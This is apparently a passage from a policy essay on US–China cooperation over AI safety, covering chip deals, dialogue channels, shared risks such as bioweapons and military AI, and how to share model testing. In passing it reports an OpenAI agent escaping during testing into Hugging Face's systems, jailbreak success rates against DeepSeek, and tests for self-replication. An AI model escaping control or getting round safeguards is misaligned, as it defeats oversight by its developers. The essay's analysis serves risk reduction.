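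Some advocates of AI safety might welcome trading chips for safety limits, since the trade could persuade China to accept limits it would otherwise refuse. But the limits would last only as long as the chip sales, and the chips would make Chinese AI more capable in the meantime. Offering chips may also win fewer concessions than Americans expect. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence.

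The Shenzhen summit was a small test of this separation. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, but the meeting went ahead. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that competition over AI would not affect this agreement. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only a general appeal by Xi for human control of AI.

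The two governments had argued about chips for years, so one more restriction was unlikely to end the talks. Taiwan is a harder test. Xi raised it in Shenzhen in the same conversation as AI and trade, and warned of "major setbacks" to the relationship. Trump also links issues. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, he called a possible arms package for Taiwan a "negotiating chip".

Kimmel recommends leaving export controls in the economic channels that already handle them, so that safety talks can concentrate on risks to both countries. Kimmel wrote this shortly before the September summit, and the two governments then put the safety talks in an economic channel too. They could still follow the advice by having He and Bessent oversee a separate working group whose members have no say over tariffs or chips. But Bessent's speech of 10 November suggests that he does not see the subjects as separate.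 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the speech moved from testing AI models to tariff cuts and farm purchases, treating them all as parts of one relationship built on "balance and reciprocity".

### Did research ties survive because they were about research?

While official contact on AI lapsed in 2025 and early 2026, researchers kept meeting. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate, makes the stronger claim that research cooperation intensified. It covers joint work on risks, vocabulary and standards, and its main examples are these:

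- The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue since October 2019. It outlasted the pandemic, a trade war and the Taiwan crisis of 2022, and produced a glossary of AI terms that the two institutions updated in January 2026.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from both countries five times since October 2023.
- In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research.

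These examples show that contact survived, but the essay has no count of joint papers, projects or participants from before and after the freeze, so we can't tell whether contact grew. Other research ties suffered. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative prosecuted several academics over their links with China, and many others became wary of working with Chinese colleagues.

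China Focus gives three reasons why AI research ties have survived: the technical risks threaten both countries, AI has no established international body to assess them, and people who trained together now work in key institutions on both sides. The first reason also applies to climate change, yet Kerry's talks were suspended. The second explains why the research is useful, but climate has such a body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and its scientists kept working while the official talks were suspended. The essay compares AI research with climate diplomacy, and AI might not have looked unusual if the comparison had been with climate research instead.

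The essay gives a simpler explanation earlier. Private foundations pay for much of this work, and universities and independent organisations convene it, so it needs no diplomatic agreement or government budget. Beijing could still have stopped it, since many of the Chinese participants work for institutions close to the state, but it probably had little reason to. Cancelling the meetings would have put no pressure on Washington, which took little interest in them.

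If that is right, research ties survived partly because they did not matter much to governments. The essay proposes to change this by appointing people to carry researchers' findings to official standards bodies, NIST in the United States and TC260 in China. That could make the research far more useful, but also easier to use as leverage, because China could withhold its cooperation once an American agency relied on a joint test or a shared definition.

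### Ways to insulate a channel

The best precedent for keeping a channel separate from the wider relationship is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to deal with questions about their arms-control agreements. Its rules required at least two sessions a year, in private. It kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in 1983. The commission combined a narrow subject, a fixed calendar, specialist staff and little publicity, so nobody can say which of these protected it. It also served agreements that both governments wanted to keep, and the AI dialogue has no such agreements yet.

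The main evidence for a narrow scope is the science agreement, which survived because its negotiators cut it back. Kimmel likewise suggests starting with a working group on one or two subjects. A narrow scope should protect the talks from critics who fear that technology will leak to the other side. It offers less protection against a crisis over Taiwan, since China suspended the climate talks over Taiwan even though they covered a single subject.

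A fixed schedule alone has a poor record of keeping talks going. Under a 1998 agreement, the American and Chinese militaries met regularly to discuss safety at sea, but China cancelled these meetings in August 2022, along with other talks, and they resumed only in April 2024. A set date does make it easier to see when a meeting is late, as with the AI session due in November 2026.

Technical staff probably help, though the evidence is mixed. The research dialogues lasted, but they were also unofficial and privately funded, which may be why. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut the staff of its technical office in Beijing by more than two-thirds in the three years before the Covid-19 pandemic. Experts give a government a reason to keep attending talks if it learns something each time. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, made this case in July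 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She said that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and help it understand China's vulnerabilities, including "how to exploit" them. That may persuade a sceptical senator, but a Chinese official who reads it will question the American experts' motives.

Governments have less reason to cancel talks that get little publicity, because cancelling a meeting nobody knows about sends no public message. In one good example, President George H. W. Bush publicly suspended high-level contact with China in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, but within weeks secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing. When the trip became known that December, members of Congress accused Bush of deceiving them. Keeping the agenda and minutes private would be safer than hiding the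 meetings themselves.

The two governments have never tested an advance promise to keep meeting in a crisis, and neither version of the September agreement contains one. Such a promise would be easy to break, and China has already left a military hotline unanswered during a crisis. It would mean more if it named the officials who would keep meeting when ministers stopped, and if it mentioned Taiwan. Beijing may well refuse to sign that, because it would be giving up the option of suspending talks to apply pressure, which it has used before.

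## Which catastrophic risks do both governments want to reduce?

Separating AI safety from other disputes does little good if the two governments want different things from AI safety. Some advocates therefore want to limit cooperation to harms that would hurt both countries, whichever of them leads in AI. For example, if a terrorist used a chatbot to make a contagious pathogen, the pathogen would spread through Shanghai and Chicago whether the chatbot was Chinese or American.

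The eradication of smallpox is a partly encouraging precedent. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease, and Soviet vaccine and American money helped to do so by 1980. Meanwhile, Soviet laboratories were secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, as Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the weapons programme, later revealed. Both governments wanted to end the natural disease, but they did not share the goal of removing every threat from smallpox. Negotiators on AI likewise have to define a risk narrowly enough that both governments want to reduce it.

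### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They collected laws, draft laws, standards, government orders and company papers in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

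The researchers read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each discussed. Two researchers then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the material showed agreement, moderate if it also showed important differences, and weak if most of it showed different views.

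Among the risks, they found strong overlap only on unreliable systems and on users who are not told enough about the AI they are dealing with. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, among others, and weak on privacy. The two countries therefore agreed best about ordinary product quality. On dangerous capabilities, the degree of agreement varied:

| Capability | American documents | Chinese documents |
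|---|---|---|
| Helping to make chemical or biological weapons | a frequent concern | a less frequent concern; one state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals under the same heading as gambling and pornography |
| Hacking | worry about autonomous attacks, and about helping rival states' hackers | worry that models could write malware |
| Mass persuasion | a concern in company documents | little about AI models, but long-standing rules on algorithms that can mobilise the public |
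| Evading human control or copying itself | widely discussed | some evidence of concern |

These findings are already dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. But American policy again addresses some of the same dangers. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, notes that in June 2026 Trump issued an order and a memorandum on AI security that cover cyberattacks and malicious use (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

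Chinese policy has changed too. In early 2024 the standards committee TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard, then removed the passage from a later draft. That September it published a broader framework warning that AI could help people without expert training design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The two governments' concerns about such weapons probably overlap more now than the study found.

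### Weapons made by terrorists

Neither government wants private groups to have weapons of mass destruction. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that a few people could gain abilities once confined to advanced state laboratories. After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

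Limiting the talks to non-state actors excludes the two states' own biological programmes, a subject that would probably soon lead to an exchange of accusations. The US State Department has for years questioned whether China complies with the treaty banning biological weapons, and Chinese officials have made similar charges about American military laboratories.

The two governments need some trust in each other to reduce even a danger they fear equally. Terrorists can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so safeguards in one country achieve little if the other has none. Suppose each government gains 8 if both countries have safeguards, gains nothing if only one does, and loses 1 by imposing them. A government's payoff is then 7 if both impose safeguards (R), −1 if it alone does (S), and zero if it doesn't, whatever the other does (T and P). The trust threshold is 1 / (1 + 7),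 or about 0.13.

China would probably give up more by adopting effective safeguards, because so many of its leading developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse, so the only reliable safeguard for a very dangerous model may be not to publish it. If Beijing gave up 4 instead of 1 by adopting safeguards, its threshold would rise to 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, so the two governments could fully agree about the danger of pathogens and still disagree about open models.

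The two governments would also have to be careful about what they told each other. A precise account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help another person do the same, which is one reason to share ways of testing whether models can give such help but keep the answers secret.

### Attacks on shared software and finance

American and Chinese companies run much of the same open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers and companies maintain. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a small logging program built into a vast number of systems, and reported the flaw to the foundation that maintains the program. Companies in both countries hurried to install the fix. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for not telling the ministry promptly.

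Both governments want software flaws fixed, but both sometimes want to exploit them first. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials worry that Chinese spies see the reports. The US National Security Agency has also kept flaws secret. In 2017, attackers whom Washington later identified as North Korean used one of the agency's leaked tools in the WannaCry attack, which shut down computers in British hospitals and in Chinese universities and petrol stations.

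The two countries therefore share an interest in stopping criminals, but their interests conflict over espionage. Promises about espionage have a poor record. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on a hacker's intent and neither government trusted the other to judge that.

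A joint effort to find and repair software flaws would not raise questions about either government's intent. AI models can do some of this work, and a repair to open-source software helps everyone who installs it. But each government would have to disclose flaws that its own spies might have used, or be suspected of withholding the most useful ones.

Finance is a similar case. If attackers corrupted a large bank's records, other banks might stop trusting its payments, and the panic could reach both countries within hours. In 2017 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed that the G20 governments promise not to tamper with financial data. Governments could still read their rivals' bank records, which makes the promise easier to accept. Beijing holds hundreds of billions of dollars in American government debt, so it has strong reasons to want stable markets. But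 it is also building its own payment system to escape American sanctions, and the more it succeeds, the less it would suffer from an attack on the dollar system.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to humans, and invited China and Russia to do the same. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words.

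A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons requires hardly any trust, because a government that keeps it avoids starting a war through a software error, whatever its rival does. The main reason to automate is fear that a surprise attack would kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s, but it kept a small crew in a bunker to make the final decision. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and may share some of that fear.

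The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI to watch for incoming missiles, choose targets or advise a president. People often assume it covers more. The policy version of *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes it as an agreement to limit the integration of AI into nuclear control systems.

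These uses could be dangerous even with a human in charge. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. An AI system that presented the same error with more convincing evidence could have persuaded him that the attack was real, even though he was still in full control.

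The Lima statement had mixed results as a test of the strategy. A narrow common interest produced an agreement while the broader nuclear talks were suspended. But the two governments agreed on no definitions or inspections, and outsiders can't tell whether either government changed anything because of the statement.

### The 2026 understanding on military AI

Two years later, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a much wider promise. On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when militaries use AI.

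According to the Reuters report of the interview, Bessent said both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that the two presidents affirmed in Lima, because a person who launches a drone is involved in everything it does afterwards, even without controlling it.

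Chinese accounts do not confirm either version. Xinhua did not present Xi's general appeal for human control of AI as a joint commitment, and did not mention military use. A week after the summit, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about military relations in light of the meeting. The spokesman, Chen Xi, said that the two armed forces were in regular contact and that China would carry out the presidents' "important consensus", but did not mention AI (China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the transcript of its monthly press conference). He gave more detail on maritime safety talks that the two militaries had held in Shanghai during the week of the summit, saying they had reviewed how well both sides were following their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft.

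Governments often leave things out of their summaries, so Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Alternatively, the American delegation may have taken a general remark by Xi about human control as a military promise. The subject seems to have come up late. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Bessent had spoken beforehand of warnings and model testing, and its title says he would focus on "super intelligence" in Shenzhen.

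The two countries also have different ideas of what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2018 China told a United Nations group that a weapon should count as fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started and it can learn to do more than humans expect. That definition excludes almost any weapon a military would want to buy. Both armed forces could therefore say they were honouring the understanding while building much the same drones as before.

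*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Even if they did, compliance would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a human's approval can look exactly like one that does not. The temptation to cheat is also greater than with nuclear weapons. Requiring a human to approve each shot slows a drone down and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, so a country at war could gain a lot by removing the human. The broad version may therefore require a lot of trust, even though Bessent presented it as something on which the two countries do not compete.

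### Loss of human control

An AI system that escaped its developer's control and could not be shut down would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. This appears to be the clearest shared danger, but Xi has called for safeguards while Trump has resisted new rules (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026; Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

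The two governments disagree about the remedy partly because many proposals would slow the development of frontier models, which would hurt the country in the lead more than the one behind. They may also disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. A government that puts the chance at one in ten thousand will see most restrictions as a waste, while one that puts it at one in ten will not. Nobody has a method for settling which estimate is right.

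Xiao cites a recent incident as evidence that the two countries need each other. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. The incident is a good argument for having capable open models available in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that the governments need to cooperate, since anyone can use a published model without asking the Chinese government or even Z.ai.

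Cooperation looks more promising on a narrower risk. Xiao warns that in a crisis, a government may mistake the other side's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Both countries want to avoid a war neither intended, and they can work on preventing one without agreeing on how likely AI is to escape or how fast anyone should build it.

### Where would experts start?

In the weeks before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel published a poll of two groups of experts. One consisted of seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other consisted of six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety work. Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics for the AI dialogue from 1 to 5 on two measures:

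- Feasibility was the chance that talks between the governments would make meaningful progress on the topic, given all the ways in which such talks fail.
- Value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former officials and the Track II group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials put only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel notes that the software work might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

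Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models will help someone to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Of the four topics that ranked highest overall, only nuclear risk was also among those the former officials considered most feasible. They gave the other three no better than an even chance of progress, so those topics must rank highly because of their high value or the Track II group's optimism. The officials also thought the software work was feasible, but it did not make the top four.

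With so few respondents, one opinion can change the ranking. If one former official had given a topic a 5 instead of a 1, the group's average would have risen by nearly 0.6 points on a scale of 1 to 5. The former officials were all professional contacts of Kimmel, who favours dialogue, and the second group came from contacts and referrals, so respondents may be more sympathetic to talks than their colleagues are. The poll also had no group of Chinese officials, so its feasibility scores depend heavily on American guesses about what Beijing will accept.

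The poll is not independent of the document study either. Kimmel took some of the twelve topics from the policy version of Siddiqui and colleagues' work, which had excluded subjects that seemed too sensitive. Their shared recommendation to discuss dangerous capabilities and non-state actors therefore partly reflects the overlap in topics.

Xiao reached a similar conclusion from the Chinese side in the same month. Xiao sorts the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as lost jobs and harm to children, and argues that misuse offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Experts from both countries already discuss many of the technical questions, so the main obstacles are political. Xiao would begin with cyberattacks and biological misuse, and suggests that the governments agree on which kinds of infrastructure to protect and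 draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

Some of these proposals go well beyond non-state actors. A list of unacceptable cyber activities would mostly constrain the two governments' own hackers, which raises the same problem as the 2015 agreement. Xiao also includes joint action against AI-generated disinformation, but the two governments are unlikely to agree on what counts as disinformation. Xiao calls systemic risks the least politically sensitive area and therefore the easiest one in which to show goodwill. Agreeing to protect children from chatbots may be easier than agreeing on how to handle pathogens, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

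### Is it worth agreeing on the obvious?

Critics object that governments lose nothing by declaring that terrorists should not have biological weapons, and that such declarations change nothing. Kimmel describes a version of this objection common among American hawks, who say that China gives up very little in talks and that long negotiations preserve a status quo it likes. Either government may want to talk without acting, because talks give it a result to announce at a summit, make it look responsible or delay binding rules.

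Kimmel agrees with much of this but argues that some risks threaten both countries and that cooperation can reduce them. On this view, a working group should start with information that is easy to share, then move on to more demanding technical and political work. Endorsements from the two presidents give officials political cover for this work.

There is little evidence so far that agreements requiring little lead to more demanding ones. The Lima statement gave officials that kind of political cover, but no public programme of work on nuclear weapons and AI followed. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, the two presidents extended the principle to other weapons two years later, but that promise was also undefined.

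Game theory suggests that some non-binding promises are more believable than others. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise gives you no information if the person making it would want you to believe it whether or not it was true. A government that secretly let its drones choose their own targets would still want its rival to keep slower humans in charge, so its promises about military AI prove little. But in the earlier example of safeguards against terrorists, a government that had none would get no benefit from the other's, because terrorists would use the unprotected models instead. It would have little reason to lie about its safeguards, unless it wanted to burden the other country's companies with the cost.

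Asking a government to put a declaration in writing can also help show whether to rely on it. Washington could ask Beijing to publish the Shenzhen understanding, as both governments published the Lima sentence, and to say whether it covers any military decision or only major operations. China would give up almost nothing by agreeing if Bessent described the conversation correctly. If China refused, American officials would know not to rely on the understanding.

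## Can they share ways of testing models without sharing capabilities?

To keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, both governments need to know which models could help make one. Finding out takes skill, and American and Chinese testers could learn from each other. But someone who knows how to find a model's most dangerous abilities also knows something about how to bring them out. Joint testing can therefore cause capability spillover, an unintended gain in a rival's AI capability from joint safety work.

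Safety research has made AI more capable before. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted AI to follow human wishes more closely published a method in which people compare a system's attempts at a task and the system learns to do what they prefer. Five years later the method helped make ChatGPT useful to millions of people, and Chinese companies now use it too. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, give a less obvious example. Safety researchers study the inner workings of models to understand them, and this work seems to have helped developers build models that can take in longer texts.

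### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, worked out a way to compare the dangers of different kinds of joint research. The 22 researchers all work at Western institutions. They name four ways in which cooperating with a rival could backfire:

- It could advance the global frontier by making the best models anywhere more capable. A government might object to this even if both countries gained equally.
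- It could help the rival more, which matters most to the country in the lead.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, researchers who study how AI might attack a power grid need to know a lot about the grid.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then graded these risks in four areas of research. Verification covers ways to check claims, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is the shared software and hardware that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of models.

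| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

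Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals, though they do not advise against the other two areas. They graded no area worse than moderate.

The grades are the researchers' own judgments, and each covers a wide range of projects. Infrastructure got the worst grade, but it includes both a shared computing centre, which a rival could use to train weapons systems, and Inspect, a free program from Britain's AI Security Institute that anyone can use to run tests. The researchers also left out the benefits of cooperating, so a low-risk project in their table may bring little benefit.

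### Why evaluations are harder to share than protocols

A testing protocol mostly records what both sides already know. A rule that companies must retest a model after retraining it reveals nothing to a rival about any particular model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways in which AI companies' published safety frameworks differ, including how often they test and how much margin they leave between a test result and the danger threshold. Some companies would respond to a breach by pausing development, and others might delete the model's weights. American and Chinese officials could negotiate common rules on all of these points without discussing any company's technology.

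The main danger with protocols is that governments use standards to favour their own companies. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to prefer international standards to domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this lets China justify imposing on foreign companies standards that Chinese companies largely pushed through an international telecommunications body. They add that such misuse is the exception.

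Evaluations are riskier to share because a good tester tries to get the best performance a model can give, which is called elicitation. Researchers found some years ago that models solved many more problems when told to "think step by step". That instruction helped testers, but also everyone who wanted a more capable model, and some developers now build it into their products. A test can also help someone build a dangerous model, since a team training an AI to break into networks has to measure whether it is improving.

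Tests for biological or cyber weapons also draw on specialist knowledge that governments keep secret for reasons unrelated to AI. If the two countries test a model together, at least one may have to give the other privileged access to it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for biased or false answers have none of these problems. Such tests are safe to share because they have little to do with weapons, which also means they would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

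### What experts can say in unofficial talks

Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, looked for topics that experts could discuss in Track II talks without helping a rival. They worried that experts might pass on technical know-how or reveal how capable their country's models are. Experts can reveal this by accident. If an American mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a particular danger, the Chinese participants may conclude that the models have become capable enough to need the test.

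The topics they consider lower-risk include:

- lessons from putting safety practices to work, such as outside audits and risk assessments before release
- how much access auditors should have to a model
- "red lines" that no developer should cross
- how an AI catastrophe might happen, using published research
- a few technical safety methods that do little to make a model more useful, such as ways to detect when a model is behaving abnormally

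Guest and Williams separate tests for offensive abilities, such as helping to make weapons, from tests for evasive ones, such as a model copying itself to a computer its developer does not control. They would let experts exchange technical details only about the tests for evasive abilities. A rival that learns to elicit an offensive ability could use it as a weapon, but it is hard to see how a country would attack another with an AI that escapes the attacker's control.

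This distinction was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Guest and Williams already warned that tests of whether a model can survive on its own might help people build better agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. Agents have since become a major product of the leading companies. A model escaping its developer's computers may also have to break into someone else's, as an OpenAI agent reportedly did with Hugging Face, so a test of its ability to escape is partly a test of its ability to hack. Experts could still compare how they seal off a test environment and what they count as an escape, without sharing the test tasks.

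Guest and Williams also note that a government may prefer its rival not to know how strong the rival's own offensive models are, because the uncertainty makes those models harder to plan with. This is an argument against sharing good tests of any kind, but it is weak for models with published weights. If a Chinese company is about to publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen, Americans are safer if the company finds out before releasing it.

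### Sharing how to look

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted on QOSHE, Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share how they look for risks but withhold the specifics of what they find. They compare this to the care American scientists took during the Cold War when they told the Soviet Union about ways to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

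Under this rule the two countries could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, and how to use other AI models to do some of this testing. They would not reveal the tactics that work. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies safely. In these studies, people with different levels of training attempt a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, and researchers compare those who have an AI's help with those who have only published literature.

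Knight and Singer make a similar distinction for safeguards. They would allow discussion of filters and other tools that work outside a model, but not of anything that requires access to its inner workings.

Testing methods include many kinds of information. The number of people in a study is harmless to share, but a prompt that gets a model to explain a dangerous procedure is not. Negotiators would have to decide how to handle each part of a test separately.

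### One test in seven layers

Suppose a company wants to test whether its new model would help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The table below divides that test into seven layers. Its recommendations come from applying the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues, Guest and Williams, and Knight and Singer to this case, not from any official list.

| Layer | What a rival would learn | What to do with it |
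|---|---|---|
| Threat description: who might misuse the model, and for what kind of help | Which dangers worry you | Publish in general terms; withhold particular pathogens and methods |
| Test procedure: how testers run the study | How thorough you are | Publish |
| Scoring rule: how they grade answers and what score counts as dangerous | How much risk you accept | Publish; withhold the answer key |
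| Question set | What your experts consider dangerous, and exactly what you will ask | Publish harmless samples; withhold the rest |
| Elicitation methods | How to get more out of its own models | Withhold; publish how much effort testers made |
| Results | How capable your models are | Publish for released models; for others, exchange in confidence only whether they passed |
| Fixes | How to block misuse, and perhaps how to get round the block | Publish the general approach; exchange specific flaws in confidence; withhold exact settings |

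The upper layers matter more than they may seem to. Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed research institute, counts a hacking task as solved if a model succeeds in any of five attempts. Under this rule, a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving the task. A laboratory that allowed only one attempt would report 20% for the same model. The two countries could account for this difference by publishing the number of attempts, which would reveal nothing of value.

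Elicitation is the hardest layer to share because it is the most sensitive and determines whether a test finds anything. Suppose the two governments agree to hold back any model that answers more than half of a set of dangerous questions. A model answers 30% when asked plainly, but 60% after skilled testers have worked on it for a week. A country with less skilled testers would follow the agreed procedure faithfully and still release the model.

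The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on how hard testers must try. A protocol could specify the hours of expert work, the computing power, and whether testers must retrain the model so it stops refusing questions. Retraining matters most for models with published weights, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it too. Before OpenAI published the weights of a model in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The company publicly described the approach and its overall findings, so others could copy the idea without getting the dangerous model.

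Test results are more sensitive the earlier a government shares them. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, so publishing its score reveals little. A score for an unreleased model shows how far ahead or behind its developer is, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, knowing this can lead teams to cut corners on safety. Even a confidential "pass" reveals to the other government that a new model exists.

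Fixing a flaw sometimes requires telling the other side the details. If American testers find a sequence of words that switches off a Chinese model's safeguards, the developer can repair the fault only if someone describes it. The warning would have to arrive before the developer published the weights.

### Joint tests without China

The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024. A month earlier, an international network of AI safety institutes had run a trial in which members from several countries all tested a single model. Bucknall and colleagues note that the trial used Inspect and a similar program from Singapore. The network's ten founding members included the European Union and Kenya, but not China.

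China has mainly supplied the models for these tests. In July 2026, the American and British institutes jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Those eleven days were the last chance to act on a serious finding, and testers would need an agreed way to reach a Chinese company during a period like this.

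The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests Chinese models on its own. NIST, the standards agency to which it belongs, lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among its work in 2026. Knight and Singer cite earlier American government research which found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. When testers used common tricks for getting round safeguards, it gave harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. These results give Washington a practical reason to want better testing in China.

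### Shanghai AI Lab's tests

Chinese researchers test American models too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) assessed 18 models (eight Chinese, nine American and one French) for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It placed models in a green zone for manageable risk, a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards, or a red zone in which the developer should suspend development or release.

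The lab put no model in the red zone for any risk. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none had crossed into it for hacking. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed work to reach a firmer conclusion. Knight and Singer put this more strongly, writing that the lab identified these risks in most models.

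The lab ran its biology tests on Inspect, using public question sets. In one test, models had to find deliberate mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 45.1% right, human experts 38.4%, and the best Chinese model 21.6%. In a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, every model beat the experts' 60.5%, including a small one from Alibaba. However, that expert score came from only two people, and testers can't use a test that every model passes to decide which ones to worry about. The lab did not study whether the models helped people do anything in practice.

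These models are all old now, but the exercise shows how much of a test the two countries can share without an agreement. A Chinese state-backed laboratory tested American models with a British government program and public questions, then published its thresholds and scores. The contents of its next report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), list five kinds of risk but omit biology and chemistry. The lab may have had nothing new to report, or it may have decided to keep such results private.

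Other Chinese institutions also publish their methods. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and several partners released a set of tests for severe risks in February 2026 (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, *ForesightSafety Bench*, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites two more recent Chinese documents: a July revision of the framework behind the Shanghai tests and a September revision of the national framework from the standards committee TC260.

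### What could an official exchange add?

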